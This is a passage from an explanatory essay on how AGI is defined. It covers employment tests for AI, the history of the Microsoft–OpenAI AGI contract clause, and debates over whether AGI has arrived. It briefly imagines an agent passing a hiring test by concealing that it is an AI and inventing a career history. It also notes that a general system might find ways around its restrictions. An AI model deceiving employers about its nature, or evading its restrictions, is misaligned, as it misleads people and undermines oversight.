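The list of paid jobs also changes as machines take them over. Nilsson mentioned the makers of buggy whips, who lost their work when cars replaced horse-drawn carriages. If a definition counts only work that people are still paid to do, each task a machine learns to do may drop off the list. Epoch's chart-making task disappeared from its trial in this way. A machine could keep getting better without ever being able to do half of the remaining work.

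A list fixed at one date avoids this problem but becomes outdated. Much of the work in 1900 was farm work, and tractors and harvesters now do a great deal of it without being generally intelligent. A better list would keep recently automated tasks and add new kinds of work as they appeared, with a date on each version so that scores remained comparable.

Machines may also change a job without copying the person who did it. The computer scientist Ernest Davis points out in an OECD contribution that a new technology often transforms the whole process. A dishwashing machine doesn't use a sponge, and it can't scrape the plates or put them away, but restaurants reorganised their kitchens around it. An employment test that required a machine to do every task in the old job would miss this economic effect. That is acceptable in a test for general intelligence, because the restaurant's staff supplied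 the flexibility by rearranging the work.

### Could many narrow programs pass together?

Nilsson wrote of "AI programs" in the plural, and OpenAI's definition uses the plural "systems". Read literally, both would allow a thousand specialised programs, each able to do one job, to pass together. Such a collection would transform the economy, but none of its programs would have to be general. MIRI's "Kludge AI", a collection of the best narrow programs, shows the same problem on a smaller scale.

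Requiring a single system wouldn't help much, because a developer could put all thousand programs behind one interface and add another program to send each request to the right one. From the outside, the collection would look like one system. We also can't reject it just because it has parts, since a general system might have specialised parts too.

A better test would include jobs that the developers hadn't prepared for. If a new occupation appeared, a collection of narrow programs would fail until someone wrote another program for it. A system that could read the training manual, practise and do the job within a week would have shown an ability to learn that the collection lacks. Harbour, the imaginary port system that learns desk jobs within days but communicates only in tables and diagrams, would do very well on such a test. The Remote Labor Index keeps 230 of its 240 projects private,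 which makes it harder to prepare for particular projects but doesn't test whether an agent can learn a profession that is new to it.

### Getting hired without being recognised

The "Economic Turing Test" of Anthropic's Ben Mann again requires AI to pass as human, because an agent must get hired without revealing that it is an AI. *Pathways to AGI* reports that Mann uses the test to define "transformative AI", a term he prefers to AGI. By his definition, AI becomes transformative when it can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by pay.

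It is sensible to hide the machine's identity, because an employer might reject good work on learning that an AI did it, or forgive bad work out of enthusiasm for new technology. GDPval hides the origin of the work for the same reason, but its judges only have to decide which piece of work is better. Patwardhan and colleagues admit that the judges could sometimes guess which model had produced the work, and that Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Recognising a model could bias the comparison, but the rules didn't count it as a failure.

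In Mann's test, the same slip would make an agent fail. An agent that finished a week's work in four minutes would have to hold it back until Friday, and it might have to invent a career history and explain its absence from office events. Harbour could do the firm's accounts perfectly and still fail the interview. These demands test how well an agent can imitate an employee, so the test still relies on the imitation criterion even though it began with useful work.

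Employers could keep the trial period but know from the start that the candidate was an AI. They would give it the same assignments as a human candidate and have someone else judge the finished work without knowing who produced it. An agent that did the job well would then pass without having to pretend to be human.

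## Who decides which definition counts?

For several years, OpenAI's definition of AGI, which is based on economically valuable work, was also a term in its contract with Microsoft. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI in return for rights to its technology, and some of those rights would end once OpenAI built AGI. The companies therefore had to agree on who would decide whether a machine was an AGI, and they changed the arrangement several times between 2019 and 2026.

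### The AGI clause

In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and received a commercial licence. Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) records that OpenAI announced at the time that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". The contract became public as an exhibit in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the contract defines AGI almost exactly as OpenAI's charter does, except that it uses "system" where the charter uses "systems". Read literally, the contract's definition would not have counted a thousand separate programs that could each do one job.

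OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide whether the company had built AGI. VentureBeat reported in 2023 that the board had six directors, three of them OpenAI executives, and that Microsoft's licences would not cover any system the board judged to be AGI. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thought it unusual to give a board such a specific question but saw no legal obstacle.

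The definition would have given the directors little guidance because, as with the paralegal's firm, it leaves open details that the verdict depends on. Most directors were supposed to hold no shares in OpenAI, which would have reduced personal conflicts of interest. But declaring AGI would have given the organisation they governed exclusive control of its most valuable technology.

According to a December 2024 report by The Information, which Willison quotes, OpenAI and Microsoft later added a financial condition, agreeing in 2023 that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. This made commercial sense because Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI could pay it everything it was due.

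The profit threshold is a very poor definition of general intelligence. A system that only chose which advertisements to show might earn $100 billion, while a far more versatile system might earn much less because competitors sold something similar cheaply. The threshold was also less objective than it looked, since the systems only had to be *able* to earn the money. OpenAI could have argued that a new model had this ability before selling any access to it.

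Microsoft (2025) announced new terms that October, after nearly a year of negotiations that had reportedly caused significant tension (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even if they included an AGI, but those rights would be exclusive only until AGI. Once the panel verified AGI, OpenAI would stop sharing its revenue with Microsoft. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or after 2030, whichever came first.

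The revenue share gave both companies a large financial interest in the panel's decision. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* puts the share at about 20 per cent of OpenAI's revenue, which GeekWire reports was more than $20 billion in 2025. At that level of revenue, a verified declaration would have saved OpenAI roughly $4 billion a year.

An outside panel was a sensible response to this conflict, but the announcement didn't name its members or give the definition they would apply. GeekWire describes the panel as declaring AGI itself, but the companies gave it only the power to check a declaration by OpenAI. If OpenAI had built an AGI and not declared it, the announced terms would not have let the panel intervene.

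On 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft stated that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for applying it had not changed. Under amended terms that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft's licence to models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will share its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. In July, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported that the companies had revised their partnership again, but the loss of exclusivity it describes was already in the April terms.

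The April announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison concludes from the phrase about technology progress that the clause no longer applies, and Quartz (2026) infers that Microsoft no longer needs to assess whether OpenAI has achieved AGI to determine its obligations. They are right about the payments, and Microsoft has no exclusive licence left to lose. Its rights to confidential research methods are less clear. The announcement covers only models and products, so the October rule may still apply to those methods.

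Before the April amendment, Reuters compared the AGI clause with early catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified kind of disaster occurs. After a hurricane in 2008, a reinsurer and its bondholders fought for five years over what their bond covered. Later bonds increasingly used triggers that are easy to observe, such as the wind speed at a particular place.

OpenAI and Microsoft made a similar change when they replaced AGI with dates and a maximum payment, though Aguilera Briones cautions that they did not explain why. Everyone can agree on whether it is 2030 without a panel of experts, but a date doesn't measure what any machine can do.

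### Has AGI already arrived?

According to Reuters, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that people hadn't really noticed. In a later interview with CNBC, he called AGI a "near-term thing". He was presumably using the term in two senses, since AGI can't both exist already and be still to come. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had dismissed AGI as "senseless benchmark hacking" and proposed looking for 10 per cent growth in the world economy instead. AGI has not arrived by that standard, but growth depends on investment, regulation and how quickly businesses adopt the technology, as well as on what a machine can do.

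In 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues made a more careful case that AI already has human-level general intelligence. They argue that general intelligence shouldn't require perfection or mastery of every field, because no person has either. Their definition requires breadth, but a system can have serious weaknesses and still qualify, as people do.

ARC Prize did not credit GPT-6 Astra with AGI, despite the model's near-perfect score on the foundation's games. ARC Prize's definition requires a system to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

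People can accept the same test results and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived, because they disagree about how much a system's gaps matter. Those who say it has arrived have to specify which gaps would disqualify a system. Otherwise they could excuse every failure as a weakness that people also have. ARC Prize's definition, by contrast, is too strict for any person to meet if we read it literally, because no individual can learn every skill that some human can.

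### One claim under several definitions

In June 2026, Aguilera Briones examined how much the choice of definition affects whether a system counts as AGI. The paper applies several families of definition to one claim, that current generative AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It evaluates each family by asking whether competent testers would agree on the result, whether the definition requires breadth, whether it specifies how autonomous the system must be, what it compares the system with, and whether the rule stays comparable over time.

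The table gives the verdicts, which rest on evidence from 2024 and 2025.

| Family of definition | Is the claim correct? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on a chosen set of tasks | Yes, if the tasks are broad enough | The systems beat people on those tasks |
| Economically valuable work | Undecided | No evidence that they could replace workers broadly |
| Levels of AGI | No | They were only at the "Emerging" level |
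| Human cognitive abilities | No | They had serious gaps, especially in long-term memory |
| Efficiency of learning | No | The best 2025 competition entry solved 24 per cent of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles |

Aguilera Briones also includes people who reject any single definition of AGI. They would decline to give a verdict.

Only the performance-based definition supported the claim. This is hardly surprising, because Aguilera Briones constructed both from widely circulated arguments and the two are nearly the same. If AGI means beating people at a chosen set of tasks, a system that beats people at many tasks will usually qualify.

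Hendrycks and colleagues use the phrase "well-educated adult" for a standard that covers ten abilities, including the long-term memory that GPT-5 lacked. But someone could also say that a model outperforms a well-educated adult because it writes better essays, summarises contracts more accurately and solves harder equations than a typical graduate. Readers may mistake this claim about three tasks for a claim that the model meets the more demanding ten-ability standard.

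Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions, wrote the claim and scored the results, and acknowledges that nobody has tested whether other people would reach the same scores. Grouping the definitions in a second way produces the same conflict, but this is weak support because the same person designed both groupings. The five families also leave out mathematical definitions like Legg and Hutter's.

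Some of the evidence is out of date, since newer systems solve most of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and complete far more freelance projects. The method would still be useful with new evidence, but these verdicts are not a reliable judgement on the models of late 2026.

The framework also covers who controls a definition: who wrote it, who gains from the verdict, who certifies that a system has met it, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may change it. Aguilera Briones doesn't turn the answers into a score, since a company's financial interest in a definition doesn't make the definition wrong, though it does give other people a reason to want an independent check. Under the original Microsoft agreement, OpenAI supplied the definition, had an interest in the result and made the decision. The 2025 panel changed only who made the decision, and only in part.

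OpenAI and Microsoft could renegotiate a definition of AGI that caused them trouble, but a government that had copied it into law would have no part in those negotiations. Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that policies mentioning AGI could apply differently depending on how it is defined, and the computer scientist Pei Wang called it "simply impossible" to write a regulation that fits every definition.

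Aguilera Briones argues that countries which import such definitions need "definitional sovereignty", the ability to examine them, contest them and refuse later revisions. The paper's main example is Latin America, where 19 countries produce about 6.6 per cent of the world's output but receive 1.12 per cent of global investment in AI. Employing a few people who can evaluate a foreign definition would cost these countries much less than building competing models.

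Shared definitions let countries compare results and spare small states the work of writing their own. Aguilera Briones accepts these benefits and objects only to adopting a definition without being able to challenge it. Aguilera Briones also warns that moving the decision to another country would not be enough, because a national ministry or favoured company could write a definition to suit itself.

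### Would more evidence end the dispute?

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced the idea of an "essentially contested concept", such as democracy or art. Two people may agree on every fact about a country's elections, courts and newspapers and still disagree about whether it is a democracy. One cares most about free elections, and the other thinks they matter little when a few rich families own all the newspapers. Calling a country a democracy expresses approval as well as describing it, so their argument is partly about what deserves approval.

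Aguilera Briones thinks general intelligence is at least similar to an essentially contested concept, one whose proper use people continually dispute. People use the term to express admiration, it combines many abilities, and new cases can change how they apply it. In 2023, Microsoft researchers wrote that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI. Their critics largely agreed about what the model could do but denied that it amounted to general intelligence, so more demonstrations of the same abilities would not have settled the argument.

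Gallie also required the rival sides to recognise a common example. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI meets this condition. AGI partly meets it, because most definitions treat people as generally intelligent, though Gopnik and some others reject the idea of general intelligence altogether.

Scientific terms have often started out vague and become precise through use, which gives some reason to expect the same of AGI. For example, if early thermometer makers marked a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer at the freezing and boiling points of water and divided the space between into equal degrees, the two gave different readings between those points. Physicists improved the instruments and developed a theory that explained why the readings differed, rather than concluding that temperature depended on one's values.

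AGI could follow this course if its measures turned out to track the same underlying quantity. At present they can rank systems differently. GPT-6 Astra scored slightly higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on ARC-AGI-3, but Fable 5.2 completed about twice as many freelance projects. This doesn't prove that no common quantity exists, since thermometers also disagreed at first, but nobody yet has a theory for correcting one score to match the other.

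A term can also become precise because an accepted authority chooses a definition. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted for a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. The discovery of other large objects beyond Neptune had made the question pressing, but astronomers could still have chosen a definition that included Pluto. Most astronomers and textbook publishers followed the decision, although some still object. AI has no body with comparable authority, and a decision about AGI could affect share prices and laws, which Pluto's status did not.

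More evidence could end the argument about a particular machine. Suppose one system could learn any job as quickly as a capable person, had no serious gap in any of the ten abilities and could do nearly all paid work. It would meet every demanding definition in the table, so supporters of those definitions could all call it an AGI without agreeing on what the word means. People who disagree about the definition of democracy still agree that an absolute monarchy isn't one. Aguilera Briones's conclusion, that we can't *assume* evidence alone will settle the matter, is therefore easier to defend than the claim that it never could.

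### Should researchers stop aiming for AGI?

Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Christopher Graziul and colleagues argue in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) that the term "AGI" is a bad guide for the field. They think it creates an illusion of agreement and lets researchers postpone deciding what kind of generality they want and why. For example, one laboratory might train models to learn unfamiliar games while another trains them to complete freelance projects. Both could tell their funders that they were working towards AGI, though success at one goal might contribute little to the other. The paper recommends that the field adopt more specific and more varied goals, and give people outside it a larger role in choosing them.

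Part of this argument is hard to rebut. A research team learns much more about what to build from "build a system that can learn a new office job from its training manual within a week" than from "build AGI", and outsiders can judge whether the specific goal is worth pursuing. It is also easier to object to a specific goal than to one that everyone interprets differently.

But a collection of specific goals may leave out generality itself, because people might never ask whether any of the systems could handle a task that no team had chosen. Researchers need a term for that ability. So do people who worry about it, because a system that can handle unforeseen tasks may also find unforeseen ways around its restrictions.

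Dropping the term might not help much either, because people would probably replace it with something equally vague. According to Reuters, Altman now talks about "superintelligence", including a system that could be a better president of the United States than a human. Voters don't agree on what makes a good president, so this would be even harder to test than economically valuable work.

Medicine has a similar problem with the word "health". People disagree about what it includes, partly because their values differ, but doctors still use it. Clinical trials measure specific outcomes, such as blood pressure or five-year survival, rather than "health" itself, and insurers pay for specified operations. AI researchers can similarly keep AGI as the name of a subject while giving their experiments narrower goals. A contract or law that has to take effect at a definite point should specify which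 test it relies on and who will carry it out, because the word "AGI" doesn't determine either.
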